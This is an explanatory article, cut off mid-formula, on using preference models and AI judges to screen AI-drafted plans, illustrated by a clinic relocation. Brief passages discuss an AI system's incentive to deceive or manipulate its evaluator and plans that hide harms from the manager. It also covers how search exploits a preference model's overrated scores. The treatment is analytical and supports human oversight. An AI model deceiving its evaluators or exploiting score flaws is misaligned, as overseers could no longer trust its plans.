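# Using AI Critics and Preference Models to Screen Plans: What Learned Models of Human Preference Can and Cannot Reliably Do

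## What does it mean to screen plans with a model of human preferences?

In plan screening, one AI system drafts many plans for a task, and a second predicts how people would judge each one. Whoever runs the process uses these predictions to discard some plans before anyone acts on them. The first system is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text. Researchers call the second a preference model, though many call it a reward model because developers also use its scores as the reward when training other AI systems. A plan here is any described course of action that someone can judge before it is carried out.

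Suppose a clinic has to move to a new building across town. The manager gives an AI system the budget, the floor plans and the date the lease ends, and asks for twenty plans. One closes the clinic for three weeks in the middle of flu season. Another moves everything in a single night. A third keeps a small service running at the old address while the departments move one by one. A fourth saves money by quietly cancelling the appointments of the patients least likely to complain. A fifth is quick, cheap and considerate, but relies on an old goods lift that may not hold the X-ray machine. The twenty plans are the candidate set, and the manager has time to read perhaps five of them.

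A preference model might do three jobs for her: discard the bad plans, pick the best one, or suggest plans that nobody had listed. These jobs make different demands, though people often speak of them as one ability. To discard bad plans, the model has to be right about large differences. If it cuts twenty plans to six and a good one survives, the order of the six hardly matters. Strictly speaking, screening is only this first job, and someone or something else chooses among the survivors. To pick the best plan, the model has to be right about small differences among plans that are all fairly good. Searching for the highest score also tends to turn up plans that the model overrates.

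A preference model only scores the plans it receives, so something else has to generate them. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that an AI adviser should offer a set of options with their projected costs, benefits and risks, because people's preferences do not always reduce to one known and consistent scale. No option in the set should be worse than another on every count. The clinic manager might then compare a cheap plan that requires a long closure with an expensive one that requires none, and decide for herself how much it is worth paying to avoid a week of closure.

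### How a preference model is made

A model of human preferences is trained on comparisons made by people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. The contractors marked one clip as better, marked the two as equal, or said they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. An answer took three to five seconds on average. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning what people wanted.

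Researchers at the AI company Anthropic did the same with text in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate exercise, they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful of the two. The researchers collected roughly 160,000 comparisons, left out those in which the worker had expressed only the weakest available preference, and treated the rest as equal, however strong the preference.

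From such data the developers build a model that gives each item a single number, its score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the usual construction: take a trained language model, remove the output layer that produces words, and put in its place a layer that produces one number. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 then connects scores to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of plans A and B, then

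P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the department-by-department move scores 2 and the single-night move scores 1. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people would choose the department-by-department move in about 73% of comparisons between the two. If the three-week closure scores −1, its gap from the department-by-department move is 3, and the same calculation gives about 95%. If two plans have equal scores, the prediction is 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

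Training fits the scores to the recorded choices. For each pair, the training program calculates the probability the formula gave to the person's actual choice, then adjusts the model to raise it. The adjustment is largest when that probability is near zero and becomes very small as it approaches one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that this is logistic regression on score differences.

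The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. This matters to anyone who wants to set a cut-off. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on models that score computer-generated images, recommends models that score one item at a time for this kind of filtering, arguing that they give an absolute measure of quality. That claim seems to go further than the training supports. People compare two plans for the same task, not a clinic move with a school timetable, so the comparisons do not settle what a score of zero means from one task to the next.

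A cut-off relative to the other candidates is safer. The manager could drop every plan that scores more than 3 points below the best one, meaning that people would choose the best plan over it at least 95% of the time. But this rule always keeps at least one plan, even when all twenty are dreadful. To address this, the manager could also score a plan that people already consider acceptable, such as the one a neighbouring clinic used last year, and compare the others with it.

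Developers check a preference model's predictions in two ways. They measure held-out accuracy, which is the share of human comparisons, kept out of training, that the model predicts correctly. They also measure calibration, which is how closely the model's predicted probabilities match people's actual choices. If the model is well calibrated, people choose the higher-scoring item about 73% of the time when it predicts 73%. The Anthropic team found that a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons was very well calibrated. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident, meaning that people agreed with it a little more often than it predicted. Both results concern chat replies much like those in the training data. A ten-page relocation plan is a different kind of text, so a developer would have to check calibration again.

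The formula also implies that human judges' mistakes disappear as the gap widens, although a tired contractor can press the wrong button on even the easiest pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Under that assumption, the predicted chance that the person picks the higher-scoring option is about 91% for a gap of 3, instead of 95%, and it never exceeds 95% for any gap.

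A harder problem is that the comparisons may not record which answer is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that preference data are not ground truth in the way that answers to mathematics problems are. People make these judgments under instructions and time pressure, within a culture, and may reward a long answer for looking thorough or a confident one that is wrong. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. The resulting preference model strongly favoured a fluent but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections over a plain admission of ignorance. Anthropic's researchers had written both answers, and the model had trained only on machine-written text, which may partly explain the failure. The clinic manager should expect a preference model to make a similar mistake with a plan that confidently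 quotes the wrong prices for a removal firm.

The people who supply the comparisons also disagree with each other. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, where random choice would give 50%. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, but some comes from real differences of opinion about what is better, which more accurate prediction would not remove.

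### AI judges and critics

Collecting thousands of comparisons about clinic moves would cost more than the move. The common shortcut is an AI judge, a general language model that is given the plans and an instruction, such as to say which of two plans the clinic's patients and staff would prefer. The judge needs no special training on comparisons, and the manager can change the standard by rewriting the instruction. However, its verdicts are less precise than a preference model's. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* observes that models that give their verdicts in words typically produce yes-or-no answers or ratings on a coarse scale. If a judge rates twenty plans out of ten, most of them may well get a seven or an eight. Such ratings can help the manager rule out weak plans but are of little help in choosing among the strong ones.

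She could instead have the judge compare plans two at a time, which forces it to choose between plans that would otherwise tie. But comparing every pair of twenty plans takes 190 judgments, while scoring each plan separately takes twenty. She would also learn only which plan in each pair is better, and both could be bad.

A critic is a model that writes out what is wrong with a plan. Given the goods-lift plan, a useful critic might write that the plan never states the weight of the X-ray machine or the load the lift can bear. The manager can then telephone the building's owner and find out, whereas she couldn't tell from a score of 1.4 what to check. Critics make mistakes too, and a fluent objection to a sound plan can do as much harm as a high score for a bad one.

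### Where the proposal came from

The idea that machines could learn to predict approval from the written record is older than today's language models. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), the computer scientist Stuart Russell described books, films and the web as an enormous store of information about what people do and what others think of it, including "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why". Drexler quotes a broader version of the remark, in which Russell says "almost everything ever written down is about people doing things" and about other people's opinions of them.

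Russell also had simple failures in mind, such as a household robot that has hungry children to feed, finds no food in the fridge, and puts the cat in the oven. Rejecting that plan doesn't require a complete theory of human values. A model that has learned even a modest part of what people have written about cats and children should give it a very low score.

A year earlier Paul Christiano, who later led the video-clip experiments, had proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent would estimate how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after thinking it over, and take the action with the highest expected rating. Most thinking about advanced AI had instead assumed a system that chooses whatever actions best serve its goal. Christiano's proposal goes beyond screening, because the agent uses the predicted ratings to make the final choice.

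One attraction of screening plans is that the evaluator judges them before they are carried out. *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*, an essay from 2026, discusses an argument by the researcher Abram Demski that a system has a reason to deceive or manipulate its evaluator if it tries to obtain a good evaluation afterwards. If the evaluator judges the plan beforehand, by her current preferences, a plan to mislead her generally scores badly because she does not want to be misled. In the clinic's case, a plan that includes hiding every complaint from the manager might leave her delighted in six months, but she would reject it if she read it now. This protection depends on the plan's description being honest about the deception.

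The same essay describes two difficulties. First, an advanced system might consider billions of plans, too many for a person to inspect, so a learned model has to judge them instead, and its judgments may differ from the person's. Second, a model of today's human judge has no sound way to rate a plan that relies on physics the judge has never heard of. Neither difficulty is very serious when moving a clinic, because there are only twenty plans, and they describe vans and refrigerators in ordinary language.

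Drexler's 2019 report developed these suggestions into a proposal for a component that engineers could put into larger systems. He expected developers to train broad models of approval and disapproval on news, fiction, advice columns, court records, moral philosophy and many other sources. Members of the public would then try to fool the model with difficult invented cases, and its errors would become new training data. Such a model would supply commonsense defaults and limits for plans and indicate which side effects people consider important. For example, if a plan for the clinic leaves a street without a pharmacy, someone should be told, even though the manager never mentioned pharmacies.

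He expected the model to work better for some tasks than for others. He wrote that criteria for approval may be fairly simple for a self-driving car but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. He also thought it would be easier to predict whether people will care about something than whether they will approve of it. A system could therefore ask a person when it expects concern but is unsure of approval.

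In a later essay, Drexler made this component part of a larger organisation, which he calls the open agency model. He contrasts it with a single powerful AI agent that forms its plans internally, where perhaps nobody can read them, and then acts on them. In an open agency, people give goals, budgets and perhaps a rough sketch to a variety of generative models, which return a variety of plans. Varied critics and evaluation mechanisms help people choose among the plans. Separate systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while others monitor the results and prompt revisions. Most of what the generative models produce is discarded, which Drexler treats as routine. A manager with nineteen other plans can therefore be strict and reject one for being obscure, and Drexler remarks in a note that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection.

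Drexler says explicitly that one large language model could fill several of the roles in his model. Screening therefore depends heavily on the critics being "varied", because critics that share a blind spot will all pass the same bad plan. Five critics built on one underlying model may provide fewer than five independent opinions. Anthropic's team faced a similar problem when it split its comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and used one model to check the other. The team cautioned that the check was inconclusive because both models might fail in the same places.

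### Approving of a plan and predicting its results

Drexler qualified his proposal by noting that predicting whether people would approve of an event is different from predicting whether the event will happen. A model of approval may do well at judging a plan's intended or openly predicted consequences and still miss consequences that nobody foresaw.

Two of the clinic's plans show the difference. The plan to cancel the appointments of patients who will not complain has a bad purpose that is visible in the text. A reasonable preference model should give it a low score, since most people who read it would object. Nobody would object to the goods-lift plan on reading it, because its purpose is good and its description is pleasant, and if it fails, the cause will be a fact about the lift.

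Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goods-lift plan is worth 10 to the manager if it goes as written and −20 if the X-ray machine ends up stranded on the loading dock, which has a one-in-five chance of happening. The plan's expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. The gradual move is slower and more expensive, so it is worth only 7 as written, but it has just a one-in-fifty chance of an equally bad accident. Its expected value is 0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × (−20), or about 6.5. Readers of the two descriptions would prefer the goods-lift plan, 10 to 7, so a preference model that predicts those readers perfectly will rank the plan with the lower expected value first.

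In practice the distinction is less sharp. People who compare plans often foresee trouble, and when they mark a plan down for it, a model trained on their choices can learn to do the same. A preference model built from a large language model also starts with some knowledge of lifts and X-ray machines. But it cannot learn from comparisons of descriptions to spot the kinds of failure that the people comparing them missed, and the accidents that ruin projects are often of those kinds.

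Some training methods now separate the two kinds of judgment. In a 2025 interview on the AI-safety podcast AXRP, David Lindner described MONA, a method that rewards an AI system at each step with the sum of two quantities. The first measures how well the task has gone so far, and the second represents how sensible people judge the step to be for the longer term. Lindner said the first will often be zero while the system is still planning, because there are no results yet. Anyone screening plans is always at that stage, since they have only descriptions of the plans to judge.

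So the forecast has to come from another source, which might be an engineer or a critic model that has the lift's data sheet, and it has to be in the plan's description before scoring starts. If the description includes the sentence "there is a one-in-five chance that the lift cannot carry the X-ray machine", a preference model can count that risk against the plan much as a human reader would.

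## Can a preference model discard clearly inferior plans, and when should it leave the choice to a person?

A preference model can often be wrong and still be good at discarding bad plans, because it makes most of its mistakes when comparing plans of similar quality. A plan's true value is how good it is by the standard the scores should reflect, such as what the clinic's patients and staff would want. A plan is clearly inferior if its true value is far below that of another candidate.

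A small statistical model shows how much the size of the gap matters. Suppose that

score = ρ × true value + noise

with scores and true values both scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 across the candidates. The number ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two: 0 for a useless model, 1 for a perfect one. The noise then has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). If one plan's true value exceeds another's by d, its score is higher by ρd on average. But each score carries its own noise, so the difference varies around that average with a standard deviation of √(2(1 − ρ²)). The better plan therefore gets the higher score with probability

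P(correct order) = Φ(ρd / √(2(1 − ρ²)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x.

| True gap d | Correct order if ρ = 0.5 | Correct order if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 68% |
| 1 | 66% | 83% |
| 2 | 79% | 97% |
| 3 | 89% | 99.8% |

With ρ = 0.5, the model is little better than chance at picking the better of two plans whose values differ by 0.5 standard deviations, but it picks correctly nine times in ten when they differ by 3. Gaps that large occur in practice, since the best and worst of twenty plans typically differ by about 3.7 if their values follow a bell curve.

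Under the same assumptions, the clinic manager could discard the lowest-scoring quarter of a large set of plans. With ρ = 0.5, she would have less than a 3% chance of discarding an excellent plan (two standard deviations above average) and about a 35% chance of keeping an awful one (two standard deviations below). With ρ = 0.8, she would almost never discard the excellent plan and would keep the awful one about 6% of the time. So she can use even a mediocre model to shorten her list without losing much, but she can't assume that the remaining plans are good.

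All of this assumes that the model's errors are random. They are systematic for a plan like the one with the goods lift, because every reader misses its flaw. A large gap between plans is easy to detect only when the description shows its cause.

### Agreement with people at small and large gaps

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023), an early study of AI judges, found that GPT-4 agreed with people more often when one chatbot was much stronger than the other. The researchers compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six chatbots' answers to 80 questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with about 70% of the votes when the two chatbots won about equally often, and with close to 100% when one was far stronger. When GPT-4 compared two answers from the same chatbot to the same question, it kept its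 verdict in only 65% of cases after the researchers swapped the order.

That study measured the gap between chatbots, not between individual answers, so the agreement at large gaps may have another explanation. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) examined mathematics problems for which one candidate answer was right and the other wrong. Judges identified the right answer more easily when it came from the stronger of the two models than when it came from the weaker one. The researchers suspected that stronger models write more convincingly. Some of the agreement at large gaps may therefore come from judges favouring convincing writing. If so, a sound plan in clumsy prose is more likely to be discarded than the formula suggests.

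*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, provides a more direct measure. The people who compared two replies also rated how much better the preferred one was. Meta trained one preference model for safety and another for helpfulness, and checked each against these ratings.

| How people rated the preferred reply | Safety model, safety pairs | Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | Safety model, helpfulness pairs |
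|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% | 64.6% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% | 57.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% | 53.8% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% | 56.2% |

For screening, the safety model's 94.3% accuracy on very different replies matters more than its overall held-out accuracy of 64.5%. Accuracy is higher on these replies partly because people also agreed with each other more often about them. The last column shows that a safety model does poorly on helpfulness even where people see a large difference, so a wide gap between plans helps only if the model measures the quality in which they differ.

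The manager sees only the gap between two scores, which is the model's estimate of the true gap. *Llama 2* also reports that three people rated the quality of answers on a seven-point scale, and that its models' scores tracked those ratings well overall. This is some reason to trust a wide gap between scores, at least on answers like the ones tested.

Newer models still have difficulty with close cases. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three sets of human ratings of software work, including ratings of 400 of the short messages in which programmers explain a change to their code. Six people had rated each message on how well it described the change, using a five-point scale. All six gave the same score for only 8.5% of messages, and their scores differed by two points or more for nearly half. The best AI judges from the original studies agreed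 with the human ratings less well than a typical human rater did. Three recent models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently do better.

He et al. also explain why AI judges sometimes appear to beat people on disputed items. Selecting items on which raters disagree means selecting those on which the raters look least reliable. The judge's ratings aren't used in the selection, so the judge's apparent reliability isn't lowered in the same way. When He et al. put a human rater in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, the human showed the same apparent advantage in judging their content.

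A model can also miss a gap in quality that people see easily. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compared which machine-written summaries were hard for people to rate and which were hard for AI judges, after allowing for how good the summaries were. The two groups overlapped only partly. The researchers suggest sending people the cases that are likely to be easy for them and hard for a model, which takes little of a person's time.

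### Trials with computer agents and robots

Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to the clinic's situation in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*. They studied what AI agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing should do just after causing some damage. In one case, an agent has posted a file of sensitive employee information to a company-wide chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. It could only delete the message, or it could also check who still has access, tell the people concerned and repost the file in the right channel.

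The researchers had a language model invent 775 such situations and propose recovery plans for them. They recruited 230 people to judge 1,130 pairs of plans, rating each plan on eight qualities, such as speed, focus and side harms, and choosing the better one in each pair. People tended to favour quick, narrowly aimed plans over thorough ones, but their priorities shifted with the setting. In situations involving mental health support, they gave more weight to consulting the user. The team trained a preference model on these choices in under half an hour on a single graphics processor. The model has 0.6 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

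They then simulated 50 damaged computers for agents to repair. For each task, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted ten plans, the preference model picked the one with the highest score, and an agent carried it out. In a second version, GPT-4.1 picked the plan by comparing the ten in pairs against a written list of the eight qualities. A third version used the same agent without the drafted plans or the selection step. People who compared records of what the agents did preferred the agent with the preference model to the plain agent 67% of the time, a lead of 120 points on a scale like the one for chess ratings. They preferred the version with the written list to the plain agent 61% of the time, a lead of 75 points.

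The 120 points overstate the benefit of choosing among plans. The plain agent had no written plan, and none of the three versions carried out a plan drawn at random from the ten, so some of the gain may come from having any plan at all. The 45-point difference between the two choosing methods is a fairer measure, since both chose among plans from the same source, but it lies within the margin of error. When GPT-4.1 judged summaries of the same runs, it also ranked the plain agent last by a wide margin, but it reversed the order of the other two, putting the version with the written list first. GPT-4.1 had picked the plans for that version, which may have biased its ranking.

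People also disagreed a good deal. Two people independently judged 130 of the pairs, and their agreement, measured as Cohen's kappa, was 0.15, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. If people chose each side about equally often, they would have agreed on 57 or 58 of every 100 pairs. Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in what people value. Some of the disagreement may also come from carelessness, or from the pairs being hard to tell apart, since one model wrote all the plans and many pairs were probably close in quality.

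These trials did not test how the nine rejected plans would have turned out. In simulation, a researcher can return a robot to the same starting point and carry out every candidate plan, as two studies from September 2026 did. Their scores predict task success rather than human approval, but the studies still show what a screen keeps and loses.

In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested a model that proposes a robot's next movements along with a picture of the expected result. At each of 48 moments in simulated kitchen tasks, they drew 16 candidate movements and carried out all of them. In 42 cases, the candidates either all led to success or all led to failure, so choosing between them could not change the outcome. In the other six, about 18% of the candidates succeeded, but the model's own value estimates ranked a failure first every time. The four highest-scoring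 candidates included a success in four of these six cases (66.7%), against an expected 56.9% for four drawn at random. The top eight included a success in all six, against an expected 85.4% for eight drawn at random.

These results give little evidence that the score can screen plans, even if it cannot choose among them. It succeeded in four cases out of six where chance would give 3.4, and in six out of six where chance would give 5.1. The advantage is less than one case each time, and the six cases came from only three runs of the robot. A second experiment, with 64 decisions, is not much more encouraging. Taking the candidate with the highest estimated value led to success 51.6% of the time, compared with 50.2% for a random choice and 59.4% for a perfect choice. The comparison with chance is worth copying, because a screen deserves credit only for what it adds to a random cut. A manager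 who cuts twenty plans to ten by drawing lots already has an even chance of keeping any particular good plan.

The second study is larger and gives clearer evidence that the gap matters. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested planners that score each sequence of actions by how closely its predicted result matches a picture of the goal. One task was to steer a ball through a maze. After a short search, the planner's final 64 candidates included a successful one in 90.3% of 144 trials. The candidate with the best score succeeded in 56.2%, and a random one in 34.0%. Choosing by score therefore worked better than choosing at random, but in about a third of trials the best-scoring candidate failed when another would have succeeded.

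Zhang and Li also measured how far the top-scored candidate fell short of the best one available, on a scale where 0 is a perfect choice and 1 is a random one. In the maze and a block-pushing task, the shortfall was between 0.3 and 0.4 for the varied candidates at the start of the search. It was about 0.6 for the similar candidates left at the end, as expected from the formula. After a much wider search, the top-scored candidate did no better than a random one. In a robot-arm task, the score did worse than chance even on a varied set of recorded movements, with a shortfall of 1.99.

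Their next check separates forecasting errors from scoring errors. They replaced each predicted result with the real one and scored the candidates again. In the maze, the shortfall fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so the forecasts had caused nearly all of it. In the block task, it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so the scoring was at fault. The clinic manager could run a similar check on plans that other clinics have already carried out. If a model ranks those plans well once their descriptions include the results, she needs better forecasts more than a better preference model.

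### Setting a cut-off and checking the discards

Any screen lets some bad plans through and throws out some good ones. Suppose an AI system has drafted 1,000 plans, of which 20 are harmful, and a screen catches 95% of the harmful plans but wrongly rejects 10% of the rest. It discards 117 plans, of which 19 are harmful and 98 are acceptable. Of the 883 that remain, one is harmful. The harmful share has fallen from 2% to about 0.1%, but 84% of the discarded plans were acceptable.

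Losing those 98 plans may do almost no harm. If the rejections are random, the best plan has a 10% chance of being among them, but the chance of losing all of the best five is one in 100,000, and the fifth-best plan is probably nearly as good as the best. A manager who can get another hundred plans for a few pence has little reason to worry about the lost ones. The screen rejects about five acceptable plans for each harmful one it catches, so it is worth using whenever letting a harmful plan through would do more than five times as much damage as losing an acceptable one.

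The calculation changes if the rejections follow a pattern. Suppose the model gives a low score to any plan that mentions patients' complaints, because complaints in its training data usually went with bad service. It will discard every plan that sets up a proper way of handling complaints. Those plans may be a small part of the 98, but the manager will never see any of them, and she can't tell from the 883 remaining plans that they existed.

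She can find out by reading a random sample of the discards. If she reads 50 of the 117, she should expect to find about 42 acceptable, which would let her estimate that roughly 89 to 107 of all the discards were acceptable. More usefully, she will notice if the acceptable ones have something in common. Reading survivors is a poor way to look for harmful plans that passed, since a sample of 50 of the 883 would include the one harmful plan only about 6% of the time. It is better to add plans she knows are harmful to the candidate set and count how many pass.

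Once she knows both error rates, she can also correct the screen's totals. The screen rejected 11.7% of the plans. If it wrongly rejects 10% of acceptable plans and catches 95% of harmful ones, the true share of harmful plans is (0.117 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or 2%. A small error in the audit can change this result a lot. If the wrongful-rejection rate is 11% instead of 10%, the result falls to 0.8%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction for AI judges that needs only a small set of human labels. In a test using votes from a public chatbot comparison site, the judges' uncorrected verdicts could rank the chatbots wrongly, and the correction brought the ranking closer to the one people had given.

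Developers choose their cut-offs with these errors in mind. Meta marked a reply as unsafe if its safety score was below 0.15. On Meta's test data, 89% of the replies below that cut-off were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of all the unsafe replies. That trade-off may have been sensible for Meta, which used the cut-off to decide when the safety score should override the helpfulness score during training. A screen with the same 55% catch rate, applied to the 1,000 plans, would let nine of the 20 harmful ones through.

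A cut-off that suits one judge may not suit another. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of model, instructions and rating scale, and found an average accuracy of 96.5%. But two designs that differed only in the model disagreed on 36.5% of the ambiguous items, and some models were much more lenient than others. More detailed instructions made judges stricter. Anyone who changes the model or rewrites the instructions should therefore audit the discarded plans again, even if the overall accuracy looks the same.

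Screening at least relies on the kind of verdict AI judges give most consistently, a choice between two categories. The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of stress tests, found that judges were stable when sorting replies into safe and unsafe but much less stable when giving graded scores. On records of agents carrying out long tasks, some judges missed subtle violations the testers had planted. Others marked down records in which the testers had already corrected the violation.

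### When the model should decline to decide

A screening model can discard clear failures, keep clear successes and leave doubtful cases to a person, an approach researchers call abstention. This relies on the model having some idea of when it is likely to be wrong, and AI judges are poor at estimating that when simply asked how confident they are. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) found that GPT-4-turbo matched people's choices on 72% of the pairs in one collection of chatbot answers, while its stated confidence was off by about 22 percentage points on average, mostly because it was too high.

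Their remedy has four steps.

1. People compare a few hundred pairs of answers, 500 in the main experiments. These pairs form the calibration set.
2. The judge goes through the same pairs several times. Each time it first reads a few examples of one person's past choices and then predicts what that person would choose. Its confidence is the average probability it gives to the more popular answer, so confidence is low when the simulated people disagree. For GPT-4-turbo this cut the average error in confidence to under 10 points.
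3. The researchers choose the highest rate of disagreement with people that they will accept, say 15%. They start with a very strict confidence threshold and lower it little by little. At each level they count how often the judge disagreed with people on the pairs above the threshold, and work out how high the true rate could plausibly be. They stop before that upper limit passes 15%.
4. On new pairs, the judge gives a verdict if its confidence is above the threshold. Otherwise the pair goes to a stronger and more expensive judge with a threshold of its own, and if no judge is confident enough, there is no verdict.

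The upper limit in the third step makes the method cautious. Suppose 200 pairs lie above the threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 20 of them, or 10%. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%, which is still below 15%, so the researchers can lower the threshold further. At the next level, the judge disagrees with people on 42 of 300 pairs, or 14%. The true rate could now plausibly be as high as 17%, so the researchers go back to the stricter threshold.

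In return they get a guarantee. If λ is the chosen threshold and α the accepted rate of disagreement, then

P(the judge agrees with people, given that its confidence is at least λ) ≥ 1 − α

and this holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance of having drawn an unlucky calibration set. Jung and colleagues set δ at 10%. With a target of 85% agreement on chatbot answers, their system gave a verdict on 63.2% of pairs and met the target in 91% of a thousand repetitions. With a target of 90% on summaries of online posts, it gave a verdict on 55.7%. GPT-4 judging every chatbot pair agreed with people about 78% of the time. A version that skipped the upper limit and used the observed rate alone, with GPT-4 as the judge, met its target in only about half of the repetitions.

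To screen plans this way, the manager could have the judge compare each one with the neighbouring clinic's plan from last year, and discard any that it confidently rates as worse. If the judge withheld a verdict as often as it does on chatbot answers, about seven of her twenty plans would come back undecided, and she has time to read those herself.

The guarantee requires the calibration pairs to come from the same source as the new ones, so it does not carry over from comparisons of chatbot answers to clinic moves. Jung and colleagues tested one departure from this condition by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The target still held more than 90% of the time, but the change was mild because both sets were chatbot answers from the same website.

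The guarantee is also an average over all the verdicts. Suppose people would approve the 980 acceptable plans in the earlier example and reject the 20 harmful ones. A judge that approved all 1,000 with full confidence would agree with them 98% of the time, comfortably meeting the target while letting every harmful plan through. Controlling harmful plans therefore requires a separate limit on how many get through, and enough harmful examples in the calibration set to measure it.

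Finally, the system is judged by whether it agrees with the majority, and the majority can be wrong. When Jung and colleagues collected several human votes on each pair, the majority answer received an average of 90% of the votes where the system had given a verdict and 82% where it had abstained. The system thus abstained more often where people disagreed. That is a point in its favour, but it also means that if one person decides such a case, many others may dispute the decision.

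Later work has mostly tried to reduce abstentions or make the guarantee hold in more conditions. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation before abstaining. This yields more verdicts than abstaining straight away and keeps a proven limit on the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. The paper leaves subjective judgments to future work, and most judgments about plans are subjective. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) addresses changes in the kind of case a judge receives. It cites evidence that guarantees fail after such a change unless someone verifies them again, and that cheap and expensive judges tend to err on the same items. This overlap limits the gain from passing a hard case to a bigger model.

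It is also unsafe to treat agreement among several AI judges as a sign of confidence. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. The judges agreed with the people 88% as much as the people agreed with each other on the quality of the answers, but only 58% and 66% as much on two more subjective standards. Judges can share a view that people do not hold, and a rule that abstains only when the judges disagree will miss those cases.

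*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) says that its guarantees hold under stated assumptions and do not certify that a verdict is correct, and that human oversight remains important when the stakes are high. *CS-WCP* (2026) describes a related method in which the judge returns a set of possible verdicts that should include the right one with a chosen probability. If the set for a plan contains both "keep" and "discard", the paper advises treating the result as an abstention rather than forcing a choice.

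All of these rules send a case to a person when the model has low confidence in its verdict, whether or not anyone would mind a mistake. Drexler adds a second condition. He suggests that a system should consult people when it predicts that they will be concerned but cannot predict whether they would approve. Suppose one plan for the clinic paints the new waiting room green, and another moves the service for people with drug addictions to an entrance opposite a primary school. A model may have equally low confidence about whether people would approve of either plan, but it can predict with high confidence that hardly anyone will care about the paint and a great many people will care about the entrance. A rule based on confidence in the verdict alone would send both questions to the manager, while Drexler's would send her only the question about the entrance.

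Such a rule needs two predictions for each plan, one of concern and one of approval. If concern is easier to predict, as Drexler expected, even a fairly crude model can identify when to consult the manager. The serious mistake is then failing to predict concern, because the system consults no one. The manager can guard against this as she does against wrongful discards, by reading a random sample of the plans on which the system did not consult her.

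## Why can a model that rejects bad plans fail to pick the best one?

The plan with the highest score is usually not as good as its score suggests. It usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the preference model has overrated it. In the statistical model used earlier, a score is ρ × true value plus noise, and the highest of twenty scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With ρ = 0.5, the true value of that plan is on average only about 0.93 standard deviations above the mean, and noise accounts for three-quarters of its lead in score. With ρ = 0.8, noise still accounts for 36%.

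A clinic manager who takes the top-scoring plan will therefore tend to find it worse than she expected from its score. She still does better than by choosing at random, and under these assumptions she gains a little more with every extra plan she asks for. Over-optimization is a worse failure, in which the chosen plan's true value falls as the search for a high score continues. It happens when some plans get very high scores for reasons that don't make them better.

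Suppose one in 200 draft plans relies on a grant that does not exist, and the preference model, which cannot check the grant, scores these plans above all the others. If the manager asks for twenty plans and takes the top-scoring one, there is about a 10% chance that it relies on the grant. If she asks for 500, the chance is 92%. But if she uses the model only to discard the lower-scoring half of the 500, the share of plans that rely on the grant rises only from 0.5% to 1%.

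### Best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection, a system generates n candidates and takes the one with the highest score. Researchers measure how strongly this selects with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares each plan's chance of being the final choice with its chance of appearing as a single draft. The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing. For best-of-n selection it is

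KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

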